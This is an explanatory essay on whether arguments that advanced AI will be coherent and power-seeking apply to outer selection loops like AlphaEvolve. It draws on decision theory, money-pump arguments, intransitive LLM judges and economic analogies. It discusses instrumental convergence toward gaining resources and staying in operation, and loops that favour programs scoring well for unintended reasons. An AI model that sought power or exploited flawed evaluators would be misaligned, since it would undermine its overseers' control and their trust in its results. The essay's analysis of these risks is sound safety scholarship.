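# Do power-seeking and coherence arguments apply when optimization happens in an outer selection loop?

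## What does it mean for optimization to sit outside the agent?

In artificial intelligence, optimization means searching for things that score well by some measure. An agent can do this by comparing possible plans and acting on the best one. A process around a system can also do it by repeatedly generating options, scoring them and keeping or copying the best, while the options themselves do no searching. Such a process is called an outer loop, and the options it selects among are called candidates. The difference matters in AI safety because two much-cited arguments about advanced AI usually start from an agent that has a goal. The first is that advanced AI will behave as if it maximized a utility function, and the second is that it will seek power.

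### The parts of a loop

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind program that improves other programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) print its central loop in *AlphaEvolve* as six lines of code. The first line draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other past programs as inspiration. The second builds a prompt from them, and the third has a language model reply with an edit to the parent. The fourth applies the edit, and the fifth runs the resulting child program through a test harness that returns its scores. The sixth stores the child and its scores in the database, and the loop repeats. The design extends FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

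The language model is the generator, which proposes candidate programs. The test harness is the evaluator, a function users write to give each program one or more scores, with higher scores being better. A selection rule then decides which stored programs become parents. *RankEvolve* (2026) applies this kind of loop to the code behind document search. Its rule picks at random among three ways of drawing a parent: from the current subpopulation with equal chance for each program, from an archive of the best programs, or with a chance proportional to each program's performance.

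Its evaluator scores each program as 0.8 × recall + 0.2 × ranking quality, where recall is the share of relevant documents found in the first hundred results and ranking quality measures the order of the top ten. Suppose an edit raises recall from 0.50 to 0.54 but lowers ranking quality from 0.40 to 0.30. The score rises from 0.480 to 0.492, so the edit appears to be an improvement. The evaluator also measures how long the program takes but doesn't include it in the score. Scores like this one are proxies for what the designers want.

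No part of the loop has to hold a goal about the world. The database is storage with a sampling rule. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which reports running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, describes the evaluator as an ordinary deterministic piece of code. The language model is a less clear case, because its prompt asks it to improve the program, and a capable model may well represent that aim while it writes the edit. But the loop does not depend on the model having that aim. Long before language models, genetic programming ran the same cycle using handwritten rules, which nobody credits with aims, to mutate and recombine code.

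The purpose comes from people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who worked with AlphaEvolve, reports that these experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Some designers also isolate the evaluator from everything that proposes programs. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), a physics application, a coding agent writes the candidates but cannot write to the evaluator, which stays fixed for the whole run.

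A generator in an outer selection loop need not hold a goal, but some recent ones might. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single model call with a persistent agent that designs and runs its own experiments on a program between evaluations. On two heuristic-design tasks, this set-up produced better programs than an otherwise identical one with the experiments switched off. Such a generator may well pursue an aim across many steps, so we would need to check whether it holds a goal.

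### Goalless outputs

The candidates can be even simpler than the machinery that finds them. Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the way its data centres assign jobs to machines. The winning function takes the processor capacity and memory that a job requires, divides each by what a machine has free, and gets two fractions, *c* for processor and *m* for memory. It returns

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

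Borg, Google's cluster manager, assigns a job partly by choosing the machine with the highest score. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free gives *c* = *m* = 0.5 and a score of −3. A machine with 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free gives *c* = 0.5, *m* = 0.25 and a score of −3.25. The job goes to the first machine, where it uses the same share of free processors and memory, so less of either is left unusable because the other has run out. Novikov and colleagues report that the function, which Google installed across its whole fleet, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A formula of a few lines, with no model of a data centre and no plan, therefore has a large effect on the world.

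*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose from its goal. The purpose is the job that its designers or its training fitted it for, and the goal is whatever the system itself pursues, if anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search that led to the cap took place in its designer. The definition depends on what happens inside the system rather than on how well it performs, because every system's behaviour maximizes some objective. A brick, for example, maximizes the function that assigns 1 to doing what the brick does and 0 to anything else.

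A goalless output is a candidate that represents no objective and does no search of its own. The scheduling function is goalless if considered alone, but not if considered together with Borg, because Borg ranks the machines and picks the top one, which amounts to a small search with a small objective. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into tiles. This is probably a clearer example of a goalless output, since the rule maps the shape of the matrices to a tile size.

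Many winning candidates do not meet the definition of an optimizer, but in what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each candidate is itself a search program. It runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best mathematical object it finds. Such a program searches and has an objective, but the objective concerns graphs or sphere packings, and the run stops when the time is up. A candidate can therefore be an optimizer in the full sense and still have no goal about anything outside its own computation.

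### Selection and control

The alignment researcher Abram Demski thought this definition of an optimizer left something out. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argued that "optimization" covers two activities. In selection, a process constructs many explicit options, gets a score for each, and outputs the best. His model case is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. It tries one option, such as a setting of a neural network's weights, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries another. After many rounds it returns a single choice, and the options it tried along the way matter only as information.

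A control process follows only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, must turn its sensor readings into steering while it flies, and it cannot fly ten trajectories and keep the best. Each correction affects both the result and which corrections remain possible. This makes control harder to measure than selection, because an observer can compare a selection process's output with a random pick from the same options, but for a missile the observer has to imagine flights that never happened.

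Demski puts the bottle cap at the bottom of the range, with no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat does more, since it senses the temperature and corrects it. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but he points out that a similar device could spread the link between sensing and correcting over so many parts that no single place in it represented the target. He describes plants as very complex thermostats of this sort. An outer loop can likewise select a controller, meaning a candidate that pushes steadily toward some state of the world without doing any search or representing an objective.

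Demski does not claim a sharp line between selection and control. A chess program plays a single game move by move, which is control, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones, which is selection inside a controller. A selection process can also have a control problem inside it, because a clever search algorithm has to decide which option to test next, and each test uses computing time. Natural selection fits the distinction awkwardly. Demski counts it as obviously a selection process, but it resembles an algorithm that must perform acceptably at every step more than one that may do badly for a million rounds before producing a good result. He tried several criteria for the boundary, found each inadequate, and ended by calling himself "still somewhat confused".

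In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) draws a different distinction, between searching over things in the world and searching over things in a model. Someone who wants the rock closest to a reference weight, without exceeding it, can compare actual rocks on a balance, or weigh them all once and run the same procedure on a spreadsheet. AlphaEvolve has done both kinds of search. It tested candidates for job scheduling in a simulator built on historical snapshots of Google's workloads, and candidates for tile sizes on real accelerator chips. Readers of Wentworth's post objected that a map is also a physical thing and that the difference is one of degree. That seems right, but the two kinds of search still differ in what a candidate can affect while the evaluator scores it. Demski's picture of selection, in which only the final output matters, holds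 for a loop only to the extent that discarded candidates have no lasting effects.

### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

Four common procedures fit on one scale, according to what they select and what the selected item does next. In the table, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does.

| Loop | What it selects | Where new candidates come from | What the winner does next |
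|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | A text | Fresh draws from the same generator | Nothing, until someone uses it |
| Evolutionary program search | A program | Edits to earlier high scorers | Runs wherever its users install it |
| Population-based training | A trained network, often a policy | Copies of the better networks, with altered training settings | Acts, if it is a policy |
| Reinforcement learning | Patterns of behaviour within one policy | The policy's own varied actions | Acts, one step after another |

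The simplest selection loop is best-of-n, which draws *n* candidates from the generator and keeps the one with the highest score. *n* sets the selection pressure, meaning how strongly the loop favours higher scores. Suppose each draw independently has a 1% chance of being an unusual type that always outscores the rest. The chance that the winner is of this type is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With the same generator throughout, that is 1% at *n* = 1, about 47% at *n* = 64, and over 99% at *n* = 500.

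Evolutionary search adds inheritance, because each round builds on the winners of the previous one. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of inheritance on programs that manage mobile networks. Every run was limited to 64 proposals from the same language model and used the same evaluator. Some runs generated all 64 programs from the prompt and kept the best. Runs that evolved programs from scratch generated 16 from the prompt and used the other 48 proposals for twelve rounds of four mutations. The prompt-only runs improved little after the first few attempts, while the evolutionary runs kept improving. Similarly, when Novikov and colleagues made AlphaEvolve start from the same initial program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried.

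Evolutionary coding agents build up fewer successive changes than the word "evolution" suggests. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each and traced every final winner back to its starting program. The median winner was six steps from its starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems. Most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. About 30% of the code lines the loops added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the search following a plan.

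Population-based training applies the same idea to neural networks. It trains many of them in parallel, periodically replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones, and perturbs the copies' training settings. The surviving network is often a policy for playing a game or controlling a robot, so the loop produces a system that acts.

Reinforcement learning is at the contested end of the scale because it usually adjusts a single network and never chooses between rivals. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris nevertheless treat it as selection among "cognitive patterns" inside the network, such as a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near. Reward strengthens the patterns that led to it, so those patterns gain influence over what the network does. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a second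 loop around the first, in which developers test the trained model, decide whether to deploy it, and change the training if they dislike what they see. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the technologist Eric Drexler stresses a difference from biological evolution. Failed organisms contribute nothing to later generations except their absence, he writes, whereas gradient-based training draws information even from its failures. Both views can be right, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, as a selection loop does, but uses more information than copying and discarding.

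Whether the candidate an outer loop selects affects the world depends as much on its users as on the loop. For example, a selected text that happens to be a shell command has effects as soon as someone runs it.

### Two arguments that start from an agent

The first family of arguments concerns coherence, which means making choices that fit some consistent set of preferences. Riley Harris sets out the argument in a summary of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* for the Global Priorities Institute. The premises are that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss (a money pump), and that advanced AI will avoid such exploitation. The conclusion is that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and that people can predict its behaviour on that basis. Harris traces the idea to Omohundro's 2008 work.

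Power-seeking arguments rest on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or staying in operation. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Drexler points out that, as worded, the claim applies to agents that pursue final goals. A group of theorems formalizes the idea by defining power as the ability to reach many outcomes. They show that in certain environments, the optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep that ability.

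Neither family of arguments applies directly to the scheduling function, which accepts no trades and pursues no final goal. If anything here must be coherent, it could be the loop, whose comparisons of scores look a little like preferences, or Google's engineers, who wrote the evaluator. The theorems are about optimal policies, but a loop delivers only the best of the candidates its generator proposed, so applying them to the loop requires further assumptions. The loop also puts pressure on the evaluator by keeping whatever scores highest, including a program that scores well for a reason the evaluator's designers never considered. This can happen without any intention on the program's part.

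## What do coherence arguments prove, and about whose choices?

Coherence arguments start with preferences that can lose someone money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of an academic negotiating a job in 1955. The dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank outweighs a small difference in pay. But C pays a lot more than A, so the academic prefers C to A.

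The academic starts with A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and $20, and the academic pays. The dean then offers B in exchange for C and another $20, then A in exchange for B and $20 more. The academic accepts both and now holds the original contract with $60 less. The dean can start again, so ten rounds would cost $600. An agent that someone can exploit like this is a money pump.

Someone who knows the offers in advance can avoid losing money. Suppose there are only three offers and only the last one costs money. The academic would pay $20 to return to A from B, so accepting B leads to A minus $20. That is worse than C, so the academic stops at C and pays nothing.

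Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The academic again holds A. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20 and leave the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B and end the meeting. If the academic refuses again, the dean offers to swap A for C. The academic would accept C at that point, so refusing B means getting C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept B. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means getting B, and the academic prefers A minus $20 to B, so they pay $20 to keep a contract they already had.

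### The theorem

The money pump argument supports one part of a larger theory. Let X, Y and Z be lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The notation X ≽ Y means that an agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it likes X strictly more. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem uses four axioms.

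| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | The rankings fit together in one order |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y and 0 < *p* < 1, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which is better |
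| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z for some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 | A small enough risk of the worst option is worth taking, and a large enough one is not |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome *o* a number such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ *p*_X(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*_Y(*o*) *u*(*o*),

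where *p*_X(*o*) is the probability of *o* under X. In other words, the agent acts as if it maximized expected utility. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, an agent that is indifferent between some outcome and a 60% chance of the best (otherwise the worst) gives that outcome a utility of 0.6. The academic has no utility function, because it would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A).

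The theorem doesn't involve trades or losses, so it cannot show that anything will obey the axioms. That step requires money-pump arguments. Gustafsson offers them for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

All of these arguments rely on facts about the situation. One person makes every choice and has the same preferences throughout. Those preferences are about outcomes, so A with $20 less is worse than A. The academic has money to lose, and a dean makes the right offers in the right order. Without the dean, the academic would still have cyclic preferences but would lose no money.

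### Any behaviour maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that we can't predict anything about how a system will behave just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. His essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how to construct, for any policy, a utility function that the policy maximizes. Let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, the policy gets a total utility of 100, and any policy that departs from it along the way gets less.

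Shah describes a robot that constantly twitches. It perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards those exact twitches, and nobody can exploit it, but it hardly seems to want anything. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but he argues that this is a fact about builders, so people who expect AI to pursue goals need evidence about how AI gets built.

The recipe works because it treats a whole history as the outcome. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because they may have wanted that trip. Similarly, the academic could have wanted to spend an afternoon paying the dean. Shah later wrote that coherence arguments need an additional assumption, such as that there is a resource the agent does not value for its own sake. If money is such a resource, losing $60 to end up with the same contract is wasteful, but nothing the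 twitching robot does is wasteful in this sense.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply to Shah, suggests a different test. A system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. The robot fails this test, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it as well as one that models the world and works out which twitch maximizes U, and is much shorter. A chess program is usually easier to predict by asking which move would win than by tracing its code. The formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres is not goal-directed by this test, because the shortest program that predicts its output is probably the formula itself. Shah objected that many people's best model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, but that this is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the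 world.

### Must preferences be complete?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that none of the results AI safety writers cite shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about such strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, which show how someone with inconsistent probabilities can lose money through a set of bets, constrain only beliefs.

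Thornley doubts completeness more than any other axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Treating that gap as indifference would require the egg, the album and the egg plus a dollar to have the same utility, even though the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it.

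Such a person might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, but their preferences don't force them to make both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. He shows that an agent following this policy is never caught by a money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. It also never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson's money pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley concludes that they don't establish those axioms either.

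Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose a function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any world to any other. If the agent would pay to go from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to return to the first. Otherwise it pays for a round trip that changes nothing. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. It also assumes completeness, as Shah noted, because the function gives a price for every pair of worlds. By the end they mostly agreed about the mathematics, and they agreed that an argument for AI risk has to show separately that the AI will be goal-directed.

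John Wentworth and David Lorell think that preferential gaps tend to close. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), they imagine two people sharing a pizza, each of whom can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy less than either and David likes it more than either, so John blocks a move from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks a move from anchovy to pepperoni. They do better if they agree in advance to give up these vetoes with certain probabilities, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Once both vetoes are gone, a single utility function can describe the pair. Wentworth and Lorell add that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could make this kind of change beforehand, so the pair would not have to negotiate it.

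*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) answered with proofs that an agent can avoid dominated strategies even if its preferences stay incomplete. The agent compares whole plans and picks one that is acceptable now, provided it did not earlier prefer another plan that is also acceptable now. A reader objected in the comments that such an agent makes its arbitrary choice at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's post compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule walks toward the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have set off toward the water.

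Thornley is right in his central claim that avoiding sure losses does not require complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell show that an agent that handles gaps in its preferences by veto can gain by closing them. This gives the agent an incentive to close the gaps, but it doesn't prove that every competent agent will. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that maximizing expected utility can take a lot of an agent's resources and bring limited benefits, so it isn't always the best use of them.

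### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts agrees with Shah that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function. But in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits the twitching robot, but if the robot has actual preferences inside it that conflict with its twitching, it has a reason to change.

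Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. The assistant may have preferred exactly this outcome. But if it simply prefers a better membership and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards.

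Grace describes three ways such waste could make AI more coherent. An agent may reform its own preferences, the process that produces agents may favour coherent ones, and coherent agents may beat incoherent ones in competition. She works through self-reform and says she expects the other two to be similar but has not thought them through. A goalless output such as a fixed formula cannot reform itself, but a selection loop can still favour formulas that waste less. While the loop runs, its candidates usually compete only through their scores, so competition between them is part of the same selection.

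Grace also expects coherence to make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. An agent that sometimes pushes for a result and sometimes against it has less effect than one that always pushes the same way. And an agent that values red balls inconsistently is more likely to settle on one price for them than to develop a taste for a particular sequence of purchases. These are plausible guesses, and she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She points out that humans are still incoherent in well-known ways after evolving for a very long time.

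According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), this pressure can change an entity without outside intervention only if the entity can detect the inconsistency, faces a large enough chance of loss to make fixing it a priority, wants to fix it because of that loss, and can alter its own preferences. The page also says that some entities may not be subject to the pressure at all, because they have no preferences that their choices could thwart.

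Most of these conditions aren't necessary in a selection loop. If an inconsistency lowers a candidate's score, the loop will tend to discard that candidate even if nobody detects the inconsistency. But the inconsistency has to affect the score. Suppose a loop selects trading programs by their average profit in 1,000 simulated markets, and one program behaves like the academic and loses $60 for nothing in a single market. That lowers its average by 6 cents, so it can easily win if it trades slightly better elsewhere. If none of the simulated markets contains the right series of offers, the flaw doesn't affect its average at all. Researchers use formal models of selection to study when such losses are large enough to matter.

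### Who is the chooser in a loop?

Coherence arguments could apply to the candidate's choices. However, a text selected by best-of-n makes no choices, and a formula that divides matrices into tiles has nothing to lose. Shah warns that thermostats and rocks also have preferences under the kind of definition by which a formula "prefers" whatever it outputs. The arguments fit a selected trading program better, because it makes repeated choices with money at stake. But the money belongs to its owners, and the program need not represent losing it as bad. If the candidate is a policy that has preferences, coherence arguments apply to it as they would to any other agent.

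The choices could also be those of the selection rule, which does compare options. If the rule uses a single numerical score *s*, its ranking is complete and transitive, because any two numbers are comparable, and if *s*(*x*) ≥ *s*(*y*) and *s*(*y*) ≥ *s*(*z*), then *s*(*x*) ≥ *s*(*z*). But the candidates' own choices need not be consistent. A loop that ranks trading programs by profit has a consistent ranking even if every program can be money-pumped.

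The ranking is no longer complete if the evaluator gives several scores and nobody combines them. Suppose a loop that improves document search keeps one program at a time and accepts any new program unless the current one is better on both recall and ranking quality. It starts with a program that scores 0.50 on recall and 0.40 on ranking quality. It could move to one that scores 0.54 and 0.30, and from there to one that scores 0.49 and 0.38, which is worse than the first on both measures. This is the same mistake as trading the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar.

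The loop could avoid this by keeping a record of earlier programs and rejecting any candidate that is worse than one of them on both scores, which amounts to Thornley's policy. It could also combine the scores. RankEvolve's formula, which weights recall at 0.8 and ranking quality at 0.2, gives the three programs 0.480, 0.492 and 0.468, so the loop would reject the last one. But a formula ranks every pair, even when the designers have no view about which is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the data that developers use to align AI with human values, because people generally have to say which of two answers they prefer and cannot call them incomparable.

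### Evaluators that go in circles

A loop that compares candidates two at a time can itself have cyclic preferences. For example, it might run each pair of programs on three tests and keep the program that wins more of them.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

X beats Y on tests 1 and 2, Y beats Z on tests 1 and 3, and Z beats X on tests 2 and 3. A loop that starts with X could replace it with Z, then Y, then X again.

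The loop can also end up with a program that is worse on every test than the one it started with. Suppose it starts with X, and the generator proposes a version of Z that scores 0.1 less on every test, then a version of Y that scores 0.2 less, and then a version of X that scores 0.3 less. Each new program still beats the one it replaces on two tests out of three, so the loop ends up with a version of X that scores 2.7, 1.7 and 0.7. This is a money pump with test scores in place of dollars, and it can happen without a dean, because the generator could propose the programs in this order by chance. If the loop had compared total scores, it would have rejected all three.

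Language models often serve as pairwise judges, and their preferences are sometimes cyclic or otherwise intransitive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers to the same instruction. For each set of three chatbots, the judge compared every pair. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on about 4% of instructions when the chatbots clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 21% to 23% of instructions, regardless of how similar the chatbots were. The result for similar chatbots is especially relevant to a selection loop, because its later candidates may differ only slightly from each other.

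Part of the problem is that judges' preferences depend on which answer comes first. Xu and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its preferences. Compared with a random order, this reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% for the stronger judge, but some remained even where order didn't affect the verdicts. They also averaged the preferences across all instructions and found no cycles among 20 chatbots. The strength of those averaged preferences was still slightly inconsistent, so a chatbot's rank often depended on which other chatbot was the baseline. A loop that compares candidates on many tasks should therefore cycle among them less often than one that relies on a single comparison.

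Scoring each answer separately also makes cycles rarer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that some ways of comparing separately scored answers can produce cycles, but did so much less often than pairwise judging. GPT-4o was less intransitive than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every chatbot with every other and then fitting a single strength rating to each, which makes the final ranking transitive even if the judge is not. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes removing the inconsistencies from the data used to train the judge.

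These judges are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and both studies that compared weaker and stronger judges found the stronger ones more consistent. But in both studies, asking a judge to reason step by step made its pairwise verdicts more intransitive, even though it made them more accurate in the study of judgment distributions. Newer models may therefore be less consistent than their general ability suggests.

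### The loop and its operators

The remaining possibility is that the chooser is the whole system, including the people who run the loop. These people persist from one round to the next, have preferences about outcomes, and can lose money and computing time. In Grace's example, someone refuses to buy a red ball for $13, but their AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may still be coherent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. But its owner has a reason to change it, because the two together could have done better.

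This is probably the best fit for the argument, but the operators may disagree with each other, and a group that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences for the same reason as the three-test loop. The operators may also change their minds, whereas a money pump assumes that preferences stay fixed during the trades. The experts who worked with AlphaEvolve, for example, spent months finding suitable scoring rules. If one manager favours speed and the next favours accuracy, the loop may spend its computing time undoing earlier work, even though each manager's scoring rule is consistent.

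Operators who notice this waste have a reason to agree on one scoring rule and stick to it. That would make the system as a whole more coherent, but it would not give the programs it selects preferences of their own. Whether those programs behaved more consistently would depend on what the rule rewarded.

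## Does selection make behaviour coherent when nothing in it chooses?

Economists have argued since at least 1950 about whether competition can make an industry look rational when the people running it are not. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) pointed out that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot maximize profit as textbooks prescribe, because each action could lead to a range of profits. But firms that happen to make a profit survive, while those that make losses disappear.

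Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves there too, although no traveller has changed route. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to their machinery now have lower costs than their rivals and survive more often. The industry therefore responds to the higher wages, with the average firm using less labour than before, even though no individual firm has adjusted.

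Surviving firms need only positive profits, which means being better than their actual competitors, and luck can be enough. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm's long life is weak evidence that anyone planned it well.

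Alchian did not deny that businesspeople have purposes, and he later added imitation and trial and error to his model, but his argument works without any of these. We can also infer very little from it about whether a surviving firm is coherent. A firm run by someone with cyclic preferences about job contracts, like the academic in the money-pump example, could survive as long as it made money.

### Order from budgets alone

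In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker removed selection as well. He considered households that choose at random among the things they can afford and showed that, on average, they still buy less of a good when its price rises.

Suppose a household has income *I* and spends a random share *s* of it on a good with price *p*, so it buys *sI*/*p* units. If every share is equally likely, the average household spends half its income on the good and buys *I*/(2*p*) units. With an income of 100, that is 25 units at a price of 2 and 50 units at a price of 1.

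Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated such households in a spreadsheet. Average purchases rose from 14.5 units at a price of 4 to 22.7 at a price of 2 and 42.6 at a price of 1. But of the 14 individual buyers whose purchases Peck lists, 8 bought less at a lower price in at least one comparison. One bought 42 units at a price of 2 but only 23 at a price of 1.

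Average demand here is exactly what a single shopper would buy if they maximized a utility function that led them to spend half their income on each of two goods. An observer who saw only the totals could fit that function and predict the market well, but no buyer in the simulation has it. Peck also ran a stricter test, changing incomes along with prices so that buyers could still just afford their earlier purchases. Some buyers then made pairs of choices that no fixed utility function allows. Average demand across ten buyers was also inconsistent, but average demand across fifty was not.

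Becker thought this helped to defend standard economics. In a passage quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, he wrote that households behave "as if" they were rational and also "as if" they were irrational, since the same evidence supports both. The statistician Cosma Shalizi draws the opposite lesson in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). He argues that if budgets produce the result however people decide, the assumption that people maximize utility is superfluous, and economists should drop it until they have independent support for it. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2011) also finds the defence weak. Shalizi seems right about the evidence, because we can't tell from a downward-sloping demand curve whether anyone is maximizing anything.

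The result is also narrower than Becker suggests when he says markets may be "quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading the result as a claim about efficiency. Shoppers who choose at random buy fewer onions when onions get expensive, but the onions don't necessarily go to the people who want them most.

### Zero-intelligence traders

In a later experiment on efficiency, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, describes one such market with six buyers and six sellers. Sellers ask for a random price between their cost for the unit and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and the unit's value to them. The strategy is one line of code, with no memory or learning.

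The measure of success is allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains from trade as a share of the largest gains possible. The random programs achieved about 99%, virtually the same as human traders in the same market. Sunder and Gode assumed a bug was responsible and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none changed the result.

A ban on trading at a loss is not enough to explain this. In an example from Tubaro (2009), *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers have five units that cost 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer's 10 is paired with the seller's 9, the 8 with the 7, and so on, nobody loses, but each trade gains only 1, for a total of 5. The best arrangement pairs 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5 and leaves the rest untraded, for a total of 15, so the first arrangement is 33% efficient.

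The auction's rules make better pairings more likely because the highest bid and the lowest offer have priority, and buyers with high values tend to make high random bids. Sunder calculates that, in a simple model with the least favourable supply and demand, expected efficiency can fall to zero without a price system. Holding traders to their bids and giving priority to the highest bid raises this minimum to 75%, and letting sellers quote prices as well raises it to 81%.

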